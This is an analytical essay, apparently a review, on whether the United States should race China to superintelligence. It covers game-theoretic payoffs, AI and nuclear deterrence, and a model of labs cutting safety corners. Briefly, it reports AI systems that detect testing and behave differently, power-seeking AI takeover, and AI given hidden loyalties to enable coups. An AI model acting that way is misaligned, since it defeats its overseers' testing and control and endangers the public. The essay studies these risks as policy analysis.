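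China could be racing in secret. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* points out that the American and Chinese governments and the companies have no reason to disclose their progress, so the true state of the competition tends to come out only when something like DeepSeek's R1 model reveals it. China has also told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according to a Reuters report that Amadori and colleagues cite. The lack of public evidence for a race is therefore weaker evidence against one than it looks. It still counts for something, because even a government that hid its intentions would find it hard to hide a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city.

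A quick change of policy seems more likely than a secret project. Graylin is sceptical about the race but acknowledges that the Chinese state can redirect private companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake, and that it has already pushed leading laboratories to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. American success might change minds in Beijing. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst, and a government that agreed with him would see little risk in waiting. If America's AI boom instead led to an intelligence explosion, waiting would look like a mistake.

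Even then, a new aim would not give China more chips. At the more favourable end of Lin's range, each Chinese laboratory has a tenth of the computing power of a leading American one, so merging the five largest would produce a project with half the computing power of a single American laboratory.

The evidence therefore supports a weaker premise than the argument uses. Chinese companies want to build AGI, they are months behind, and they would probably carry on if American companies stopped. That is a good reason for the United States not to stop for years on its own. But the premise "if we do not get the advantage, China will" leaves out the possibility that nobody gets it. Even if the United States slowed down enough for China to catch up, China would still have to pull well ahead and stay there, with fewer chips and with American companies copying whatever it published. Doubts about whether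 the United States can hold a decisive lead therefore apply more strongly to China.

### Control of the winning AI

The advantage might also go to the AI itself. Developers train AI systems largely by rewarding behaviour. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* explains that this leaves a system's goals uncertain, because many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Testing helps less than it used to, since leading systems can often detect that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. In a 2023 survey that the paper cites, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

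If control fails, it makes little difference which country was ahead, because both would have lost to the machine. The premise is therefore important to the case for racing, and Aschenbrenner's argument for racing starts from this danger. He writes that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". A project that is far enough ahead can "cash in" part of its lead by putting more effort into safety at the most dangerous stage, while a project with a close rival cannot. On this view, the United States should race now to gain time for that safety work.

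This is partly right, because a leader with no margin has no room to pause, as in Bostrom's example of the six-month control method. But any time the leader spends on safety shortens its lead. On Bostrom's timetable, it must keep a lead of more than three months to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it started with a lead of eight months, the most that recent averages allow, it could spend fewer than five on safety.

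Racing also uses up time that the leader would otherwise have had. In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a race that doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI is then the newest for half as long, so researchers have half as long to study it, or to use it for safety work, before a stronger one replaces it.

As a rough comparison, suppose that the stage at which systems are dangerous would last 12 months at the ordinary pace and 6 months in a race. If the racing leader adds as much caution as it has time to spare, just under five months, it has a little less than 11 months for safety work, which is less than if nobody had raced. A much longer lead, or a race that sped things up only slightly, would reverse the result. The argument for a safety margin therefore depends on how much racing lengthens the lead and how much it shortens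 the dangerous stage, and its supporters rarely estimate either.

Supporters have a better reply, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out fairly, that safety research may depend on having powerful AI to work with. Results from weak systems may not carry over to strong ones, and strong systems may eventually do much of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated safety researcher about as good as a human and then use it on more powerful systems. If the problem is solved that way, years of extra time with weak systems would be worth little. This is a good answer to anyone who simply wants AI to arrive later, but it doesn't address the point about generations, because an automated safety researcher that is up to date for six months will do less than one that is up to date for a year.

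A lead is also useful only to a developer willing to use it to slow down. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes AI development as safe as long as a system's power stays below the level its developer knows how to control. Tests can warn the developer that the next system will exceed that level, but the warning is useful only if the developer then stops. *Against racing to AGI* concludes from this that racing makes much safety research less valuable, since a great deal of it consists of producing such warnings.

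Whether a government would stop depends partly on politics. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who expect that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. The paper argues that the Trump administration would probably not put safety first even with a comfortable lead. In early 2025, a drive to dismiss recently hired federal staff targeted most of the government's AI specialists, including people working on safety. But in November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails", though neither government gave much detail.

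Some advocates of racing make the more modest claim that an American winner would be more careful than a Chinese one. They may be right, but the public record doesn't establish it. Graylin describes China's AI industry as one of the most heavily regulated in the world, with official review of models before the public can use them. That makes it harder to assume that China would be reckless, but it doesn't show that China would be the safer winner, because reviewing a chatbot is not the same as controlling a superintelligence.

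### Power inside the winning country

If the winner does control its AI, the case for wanting a democracy to win is straightforward. An authoritarian state with a decisive strategic advantage could abolish elections everywhere, watch everyone, and make its rule permanent. A democracy might do something similar, but it seems less likely to, and it might instead protect other democracies or leave other countries mostly alone. Mateusz uses the term "beneficial US hegemony thesis" for the claim that an American victory would be good, other things being equal.

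The argument requires only that China would rule worse than the United States, not that the United States would rule well. Many people who have lived under both kinds of government would find the comparison easy.

The argument for getting there first is harder to defend if the advantage changes the country that holds it. Mateusz worries that power might end up with a small ruling class of the government and the companies that built the AI, which would erode the democracy that the race was supposed to protect. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how that could happen once AI systems can do the work of the soldiers, civil servants and engineers who might otherwise refuse to take part.

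The report describes three ways this could lead to a coup. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only the leader. An insider could give AI systems a hidden loyalty, which the systems would keep as they spread through the army and the civil service. Or a few people with sole access to the most capable systems could use them to plan a takeover that nobody else was equipped to notice. The authors think democracies, as well as weak or authoritarian states, are vulnerable.

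A race makes each of these easier. It encourages governments to gather the best systems in one secret project, which reduces the number of people who could object. Secrecy also conflicts with the openness that public debate requires, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out. Solving the control problem would not help, because a would-be dictator needs an AI that reliably does what its owner wants. They note that, for this reason, reducing the danger of AI takeover may increase the danger of misuse.

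The possibility that an American victory would end in dictatorship narrows the gap between the two possible winners, and so reduces how much risk is worth taking to decide who wins. But a 20 per cent chance of dictatorship would still be far better than a certainty of it, and the chance would have to be very high before it stopped mattering who won.

It narrows further over time, since a decisive strategic advantage could last for centuries. A democracy with a 1 per cent chance each year of losing its freedom has only a 37 per cent chance of keeping it for a hundred years. If it lost its freedom, there would be no other states to help it recover, as with any bad singleton.

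The power a winner can acceptably use may also be too little to achieve its aims. Mateusz notes that racing advocates seldom say what the winner would actually do, and that the United States failed to get the governments it wanted in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq despite being much stronger than its opponents. His most extreme case is North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, whose few inhabitants have only stone-age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. No modern state could make them accept its way of life without doing them terrible harm.

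The example is limited evidence because no state badly wants the island. But a winner that wants to spare lives needs a bigger lead than a ruthless one, so the United States could gain a lead that would let a ruthless government dominate the world and still be unable to use it. Advocates of racing can't assume both that a modest lead would be enough and that the winner would behave well.

Finally, "acceptably" does not specify acceptable to whom. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum separate the claim that racing serves a country's own interests from the claim that it is good for the world, and argue only about the first. One claim can be true without the other. Americans who expect to vote for the government that runs the world have a reason to support the race. Brazilians and Indians do not have that reason, because they would live under that government without a vote.

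### Whether racing pays

Even if all five premises are true, racing could still be a bad idea if it made the worst outcomes likely enough. *Against racing to AGI* is the most systematic attempt to show that racing is a bad idea. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede much to their opponents, including that AGI is coming soon and, at the start of their argument, that it would bring a decisive strategic advantage. They then ask what each of two countries should do. The table shows one country's payoffs at each step of their argument, with higher numbers being better.

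| What the payoffs take into account | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Doubts that winning brings domination | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither competed. Racing brings 4 instead of 3 if the rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the rival races. So both race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

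The second row lowers the value of a two-sided race because of its dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five that could each kill 100 million people or do comparable harm: takeover by a misaligned AI, misuse of an obedient one, a war to stop a rival's project, a series of smaller disruptions that together bring down society, and a gradual transfer of power to machines that nobody decided on. Solving the control problem would directly remove only the first. For illustration, if the five were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance, the chance of at least one would be 23 per cent. If racing raised each danger's chance to 8 per cent, the chance of at least one would be 34 per cent.

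Several of the five need political solutions, such as laws, treaties and new habits of oversight, which take years however fast the AI improves. That is a serious point against racing, but in the second row a country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does.

The third row lowers the value of winning alone because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a small lead would be enough and because rivals could sabotage the leader's data centres. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, which is true only if "dominant" means strictly dominant. With these payoffs, racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back and better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race.

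Their case therefore rests on the last row, where cooperation raises the value of mutual restraint to 5. The game is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together but only hares alone. Each side does best by holding back if the other does too, and by racing if the other races. A country's best choice depends on p, the probability that its rival will race. Holding back is worth 5(1 − p) and racing is worth 3(1 − p) + p, so holding back is better if p is less than two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means anything, so the exact threshold has no significance. Any numbers in that order would still give some threshold below which holding back is better.

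The best reply to them is that if China is going to race whatever the United States does, most of the dangers of a race are coming anyway. American restraint would then reduce those dangers only a little and would greatly raise the chance of a Chinese victory. They answer that no country is certain to race, and that holding back makes a rival less likely to do so. They decline to say what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. The evidence on China supports them for now, since p looks lower than talk of a race suggests, but it supports them less well for the future because China could change course.

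The reply could fail if the extra danger of a two-sided race includes human extinction. The table ranks a two-sided race above a race that only the rival runs. With extinction included, that order might be wrong, and then holding back would be better even against a rival that was certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility in a note but leave it out of their payoffs. A rival racing alone could also lose control of its AI, so whether holding back is better depends on how much danger the second racer adds.

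Graylin reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He says that the two countries will deal with each other many times, and that in repeated games players benefit from cooperating at first. That works when a player who is cheated can retaliate in the next round. A decisive strategic advantage would mean there was no next round, so the argument persuades only people who, like Graylin, already doubt that anyone can get one. He also uses the stag hunt, but with superintelligence as the stag, and says the United States is hunting it alone while China collects hares. His analogy assumes that a lone hunter must fail, which advocates of racing dispute.

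Much of the disagreement is over whether racing reduces the risk of Chinese domination enough to justify a higher risk of losing control of AI. Suppose that racing cuts the first risk from 15 to 5 per cent and raises the second from 10 to 15 per cent. Racing is then worthwhile if Chinese domination would be more than half as bad as losing control. If racing instead raises the risk of losing control to 30 per cent, Chinese domination would have to be more than twice as bad, and hardly anyone thinks that foreign rule is twice as bad as extinction. Nobody knows the real figures, but an advocate of racing needs to account for both the risk it reduces and the risk it adds.

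Believing that a rival is racing can itself start a race, which is a reason to ask for good evidence before acting on that belief. Such evidence could appear. If Beijing merged its leading laboratories, stopped them from publishing their weights and bought every advanced chip it could get, the reply that China will race anyway would be much stronger than it was at the end of 2026.

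## Whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence

A country that got far ahead in AI would still face rivals whose nuclear weapons could destroy its cities. Their ability to retaliate is the hardest test of whether an advantage is decisive, because a state that can do that much harm has not been dominated, however weak it is otherwise. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and 2 per cent of China's. Before 1945, a great power determined to conquer such a country could have done so unless another great power protected it, but an invader now would risk losing cities.

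*One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a chapter by the political scientist James Fearon in the 2025 collection from Perry World House and RAND, explains how nuclear weapons changed conflict between states. States once had to defeat an enemy's army before they could threaten its population, so size and wealth largely decided who could conquer whom. Nuclear weapons let a state threaten the population without defeating the army first. Fearon compares conflict without them to a wrestling match and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weak state can outbid a strong one if it cares more about the outcome, and governments usually care more about their own survival than foreigners care about removing them. AI would therefore have to take away a rival's ability to threaten nuclear war, not just make a country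 richer, to change this kind of conflict.

### How complete a disarming attack must be

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. It requires weapons that an attacker cannot find or destroy in time, and a way to order their use. The United States divides its weapons among missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks that can leave their bases and hide, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

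Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued in Foreign Affairs in 2025 that AI would probably not remove this capability. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, they described three ways a state might try to remove it. The state could destroy all of a rival's weapons before launch, cut the links between the rival's leaders and their weapons, or shoot down whatever the rival launched.

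Any of these would have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, and each has the same chance, independent of the others, of escaping destruction and then getting past the defences.

| Destroyed before launch | Intercepted after launch | Average number that arrive | Chance that none arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | none | 15 | 1 in 5 million |
| 99% | none | 3 | 5% |
| 95% | 90% | 1.5 | 22% |
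| 99% | 90% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.03 | 97% |

A good attack combined with a good defence works better than an excellent attack alone, which is why people who think a disarming strike is possible usually propose both. But in practice, failures come in clusters. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could mean losing dozens of cities.

Strategists disagree about how much retaliation an attacker would accept. Most academic theorists think that retaliation with even a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would be devastating enough to make an attack pointless, but American policy has long followed damage limitation, which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. A leader who would accept losing two cities needs a much less perfect attack. Advances in AI would not settle whether any leader should accept that loss.

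World domination also means dealing with every nuclear power, and there are nine. If the United States had a 95 per cent chance of disarming each of the other eight, its chance of disarming all of them would be 66 per cent. It would also have to strike them at almost the same time, because the first attack would alert the rest.

### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Navies detect submarines mostly by sound because seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that some have collided underwater. An attacker would have to find every enemy submarine at sea, across tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and track them all until it struck.

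In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could overcome nuclear deterrence. He proposes large fleets of radar and laser satellites to detect submarines and underwater drones to follow them. AI would combine the faint signals and, more importantly, do most of the engineering that makes such systems expensive. In a longer version, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he estimates that a country could build what it needed two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI, probably in the mid-2030s. A surprise attack in peacetime would need less searching, since most submarines would be in port and most mobile launchers in their garrisons.

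AI might also advance submarine detection faster than navies can adapt. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century of progress, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have gone on its first patrol. The tenfold figure is an assumption, and they acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science. A country would also have to build the better sensors in large numbers and put them in the ocean, sometimes in waters its rival patrols, before they were of any use.

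The rival would respond in the meantime, perhaps by jamming signals, playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or keeping its submarines close to home, where it can protect them. Tom Stefanick, whose study Winter-Levy cites, expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. If that estimate assumes that sensors improve at an ordinary pace, a tenfold acceleration could shorten that period a lot.

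Mobile launchers are an easier target for AI because the task is to recognise a known vehicle in more satellite images than human analysts can examine. However, hiding them can be cheap. A country can hang netting over roads, build decoys and tunnels, and move launchers at night or under cloud. Doubling a launcher's speed can roughly quadruple the area it might be in by the time a missile arrives. None of this requires AI as good as the attacker's. AI may also help the side that is hiding, and *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report (Burdette, 2026), recommends that the American military use AI for deception.

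A temporary opportunity to disarm a nuclear rival is more plausible than a permanent one. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. Winter-Levy says this advantage never gave the United States the ability to disarm the Soviet Union, although Pimpale reports that many Americans in the 1980s believed they were close.

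### Missile defence

According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of hitting its target. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of stopping it to 96 per cent, but would use up all the interceptors after 11 warheads. Winter-Levy estimates that a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, though not Russia's, would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years.

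Pimpale thinks AI could make a much larger system affordable, with thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. His argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to cancel out each dollar the other spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can always afford to overwhelm the defence. The defence wins if AI lowers the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million for each missile.

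This example requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper. The same article predicts that AI could cut military costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s, which would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold cut would be difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale uses, research and administration make up 50 to 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of this work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest goes on manufacturing, launches and parts. Some parts could also become much cheaper. For example, the star trackers that satellites use to orient themselves can sell for over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

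Pimpale also assumes that the rival's costs stay the same. If AI made weapons ten times cheaper over a decade, a rival whose AI was eight months behind would pay only about 17 per cent more than the leader. His scenario therefore requires a far larger lead than the United States had in 2026, or a rival that is much slower to use AI in its factories.

The rival could build decoys, which are usually cheaper than interceptors, or manoeuvrable hypersonic missiles, whose paths are hard to predict. It could also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into well-guarded countries, and asks why a desperate state could not do the same with small nuclear devices. So even a near-perfect missile shield would not guarantee safety. The rival would also probably have years to prepare, because nobody can hide 100,000 interceptors, although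 they might disguise some as other satellites.

### Disrupting command and control

An attack on the systems that carry launch orders would require mostly software and much less physical construction, and a rival might not know that the attacker had the software. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND's Mitre (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", such as an extraordinary ability to find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks. He asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best human programmers.

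Nuclear command systems are much harder targets than ordinary networks. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground that could survive a direct nuclear hit. A state can keep its most important computers disconnected from outside networks and send orders using codes printed on paper. An attacker could not rehearse on the real system and would probably need access to the network for a long time beforehand. If the rival discovered the intrusion, it might think a nuclear attack was beginning.

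Cutting off a rival's leaders from their nuclear forces would only delay retaliation, since the weapons would still exist. Fearon concludes that the attacker would have to destroy the weapons, or overthrow the government, before the rival restored its communications. Some countries have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to retaliate if its leadership was dead. Cutting off the leaders of such a state could therefore trigger retaliation.

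The sceptics are still least certain about cyberattack. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that weaknesses almost certainly exist, and that a delay could help an attacker that could already find the submarines and launchers.

### Persuasion and economic pressure

A leading state might instead make its rival's weapons irrelevant without disabling them. Deterrence works best against a clear act such as an invasion. It is hard to imagine a government starting a nuclear war because its citizens believed foreign propaganda or its share of world trade fell by another percentage point.

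Persuasion on this scale would need data centres and access to an audience, and might take months or years. It is also doubtful that it would work. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even a perfectly worded message cannot make soldiers or officials act against their core interests. People might resist an argument more stubbornly if they suspected that it came from a foreign AI. Fearon expects AI propaganda to increase distrust and division, which would harm a country without making it obedient. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an article from Marine Corps University, treats the breakdown of social cohesion as a possible new form of war. A rival that caused such a breakdown would face a chaotic country that still had nuclear weapons and might be more dangerous than before.

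Economic pressure would need factories, energy and perhaps a decade or more of faster growth. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AGI "would not automatically convert to geopolitical dominance". Its holder would have to find tasks for which AGI was better value than the alternatives, and sometimes there might be none. The report considers how AGI could change the balance between the United States and China through growth, influence over information, new military capabilities, loss of control and political side effects. Growth could eventually help with the military routes, since a much richer country could afford more satellites and interceptors.

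Economic pressure has a poor record against nuclear states when something they consider vital is at stake. It might work better on less important issues. A far richer country could win over a nuclear rival's allies, take the rival's markets and claim most of the resources in space. The rival's missiles would still keep it safe, but it would become increasingly unimportant. This is less than the complete domination in Bostrom's definition, though a government might consider it close enough.

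### Weapons that nobody has imagined

All these countermeasures apply to methods that people can already describe. Aschenbrenner named some of these methods, including better sensors, missile defence and swarms of tiny drones that would sabotage nuclear forces, but he also expected superintelligence to produce weapons that nobody has thought of. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum essay, suggests that automated military research could put one country years, decades or even centuries ahead of its rivals. If so, the sceptics may be no more able to foresee the technology that would defeat these countermeasures than admirals in 1850 were to foresee radar.

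Fearon uses the term "AGI Calvinball" for arguments that answer each countermeasure by proposing a new AI capability. The name comes from a game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. For example, if a defender disconnects its command system, someone proposes that AI could brainwash the officers. Fearon has no answer to an AI that can control minds, but he doubts that nuclear war would be among the five biggest problems if such an AI existed.

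He replies that some limits would apply to any intelligence. It could not break the laws of physics or predict which of several routes a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. It also could not calculate whether a war would become nuclear, because that depends on too many events that nobody has observed.

Some of these limits are stronger than others. The coin toss makes prediction hard, but an attacker that could watch every route would not need to predict. Edward Geist of RAND argues that combining all the necessary sensor data may be too hard for any possible computer. Winter-Levy is reluctant to go that far. Results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the worst cases, so they may not rule out a good approximation. Other limits, such as the time people take to build factories and train armies, would last only as long as the work depended on people. The case for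 deterrence is therefore strongest in the first years after AGI and weaker if one country keeps a large lead for decades.

People have sometimes foreseen new weapons. pimpale expects early superintelligence to develop technologies we already know about before it finds stranger ones, and points out that H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a 1914 novel. But Wells is remembered for that prediction because it came true, so it doesn't show that new weapons are usually foreseen. Pruet and colleagues give examples of advances that surprised people, including the gene-editing method CRISPR and the quantum algorithms that could break encryption.

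The claim that superintelligence would find some way to defeat nuclear weapons is untestable in that form, because showing that any particular method fails would not disprove it. The claim could still be true, but a government can't use it to estimate how likely the breakthrough is or to decide what to build. It is also a weak argument for racing to develop superintelligence. Fearon argues that if AI could give its owner godlike powers, the sensible response would be to destroy all such research everywhere, since nobody could trust even their own government with those powers.

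Pimpale's version is specific enough to test. It implies that satellites and interceptors will become much cheaper, and that navies will start to find submarines they used to miss, well before anyone can disarm a nuclear power. If AI has automated most engineering by the mid-2030s and an interceptor still costs ten times as much as a missile, he will have been wrong. The sceptics should be held to the same standard. Fearon concludes that AGI "will not" undo the nuclear revolution, but most of his arguments show only that it is unlikely to.

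His case also depends on rivals having time to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that a fast takeoff could change their assessment, which depends on whether an AI lead turns into military power faster than other states can adapt. They doubt that even a sudden breakthrough would be usable at once. A president whose advisers claimed to know the position of every Chinese weapon would have to risk American cities on an untested system.

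### Fear of being disarmed

Without a test, neither an attacker nor its rival can prove whether the attacker's plan would work. The rival could see satellites and interceptors being launched, but it might not see an improvement in how the attacker analyses data it already collects. A government could therefore fear that it had lost its second-strike capability when it had not.

Russia has already reacted to a danger of this kind. After the United States left the treaty that limited missile defences, Russia developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can carry a nuclear weapon across an ocean. Fearon thinks worries about American missile defences contributed to the decision, although those defences could not have stopped Russia's existing missiles.

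Measures that make retaliation more certain can also make accidents more likely. A state might build more warheads, move its launchers faster or let junior officers order a launch. Fakti's *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which summarises Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, reports that states worried about their command systems may reduce the number of steps needed to retaliate. They might also plan to launch as soon as their sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years, and each has a 1 per cent chance of causing a launch. The chance of an accidental nuclear war over a century is then about 10 per cent. If hurried procedures raise the chance for each alarm to 5 per cent, the chance over a century rises to about 40 per cent.

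Fearon thinks an attack is more likely to begin in a crisis, because each side is afraid the other will strike first, than as a planned move against a peaceful rival. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail might feel an "imperative to strike first", and Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not they are right. A state that feared losing its deterrent might also attack the AI project before it could produce a weapon.

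Weisiger is more optimistic, arguing that military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about it. But a government that saw even a 5 per cent chance that its rival could disarm it would have good reason to disperse its launchers and shorten its launch procedures. The rival, seeing those preparations, would have good reason to do the same.

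## How pursuit of the advantage can produce a zero-sum race

A contest is zero-sum if whatever one side gains the other loses, so that no outcome is better or worse for both. Chess is zero-sum, and so is the question of who dominates the world, since only one power can do so at a time. A race between two countries to build superintelligence is not zero-sum as a whole, because both could lose control of their AI or destroy each other in a war, and both would benefit from a cure for cancer whichever of them found it. Critics of the race say that governments which think only about dominance start to act as if the whole race were zero-sum.

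Very few people have preferences that would make the race truly zero-sum. Suppose two countries each score their own safe victory as 1 and a disaster that destroys both sides as 0. For their scores to add up to zero in every outcome, each must score the other's safe victory as −1. Each would then prefer the disaster to the other's victory. The physicist Arthur Compton, who worked on the atomic bomb, took the opposite view when he considered whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere. Katzke and Futerman quote his remark that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity.

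Some American officials are closer to the zero-sum view. According to Lawfare, Vice President JD Vance warned that if America paused to work on safety, it could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, recognizes the shared danger but gives it less weight than the danger of losing. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

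### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) how the fear of losing can make a race more dangerous. In their model, each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

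In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe win at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster. The race would be truly zero-sum if e were 2, but they consider only values up to 1.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a level below s − D, so winning is worth slightly less than s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e with probability s and nothing otherwise, which is worth s(1 − e). Cutting corners to win therefore pays if

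s − D > s(1 − e), or s > D/e

The leader can raise its safety to D/e, up to a maximum of 1. If it went above D/e, the follower would cut its own precautions and win. The chance of disaster is 1 − D/e, which matches the paper's result. The table shows the results for a lead of 0.2.

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |

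The technology and the lead are the same in every row. The danger rises only because the follower cares more about losing, which forces the leader to take more risks to stay ahead.

The chance of disaster depends only on the ratio of the lead, D, to the enmity, e, so doubling the lead reduces it as much as halving the enmity. At an enmity of 1, either would reduce it from 80 to 60 per cent. Supporters of racing concentrate on the lead, but a country that announces that it wants to dominate the world may raise its rival's enmity as it pulls ahead. The derivation also shows that it is the follower's enmity that matters. If the United States leads, its safety depends partly on how China expects to fare after an American victory.

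Armstrong and colleagues then vary the number of teams and what the teams know. Each team's capability is a random number between zero and a maximum. The table uses their formulas with the maximum set to 1, which makes capability and safety equally important to a team's score.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
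| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. This does not hold when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

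In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams are safest when none of them knows any team's capabilities, including its own, because a team that can see a rival just behind it knows that taking a small risk might decide the race. The present race is closest to the case in which every team knows all teams' capabilities, since public rankings of AI models show who is ahead and roughly by how much. Keeping capabilities secret would not be an easy remedy, however. Armstrong and colleagues warn that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust they need for an agreement. In their model, at an enmity of 0.5, it is also safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than for each to know only its own.

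In the model, precautions are only a disadvantage, although a company may lose customers if its AI is unreliable. But companies seem to cut corners under pressure. In the collection from Perry World House and RAND, Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies in 2025 that allowed them to relax their safeguards if others did. Outside testers were getting days or weeks with a new AI model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held a model back for many months. Brundage grants that better testing procedures may account for some of the change. The companies are mostly competing with each other for customers, so this behaviour can arise without a contest for world domination.

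### When racing stops being the best choice

The teams in that model are already racing. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask when a country would want to race at all. Two countries each choose between a normal pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one will build AGI and get a payoff of A, while the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of building it. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

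Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so it is worth doing if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If the rival is already accelerating, both countries will incur c whether or not the second one joins in. Joining in therefore adds no further loss and raises the second country's chance of winning, so it is always the better choice. The table shows one country's average payoffs when A is 10 and x is a quarter. The values of A, x, B and c are only illustrative.

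| Second prize and shared cost | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 2, c = 1 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| B = 2, c = 3 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B = −10, c = 3 | 0 | 2 | −3 | −8 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, so a country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the second row, the shared danger is larger and the game is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game. In that game, a country does best by doing the same as its rival.

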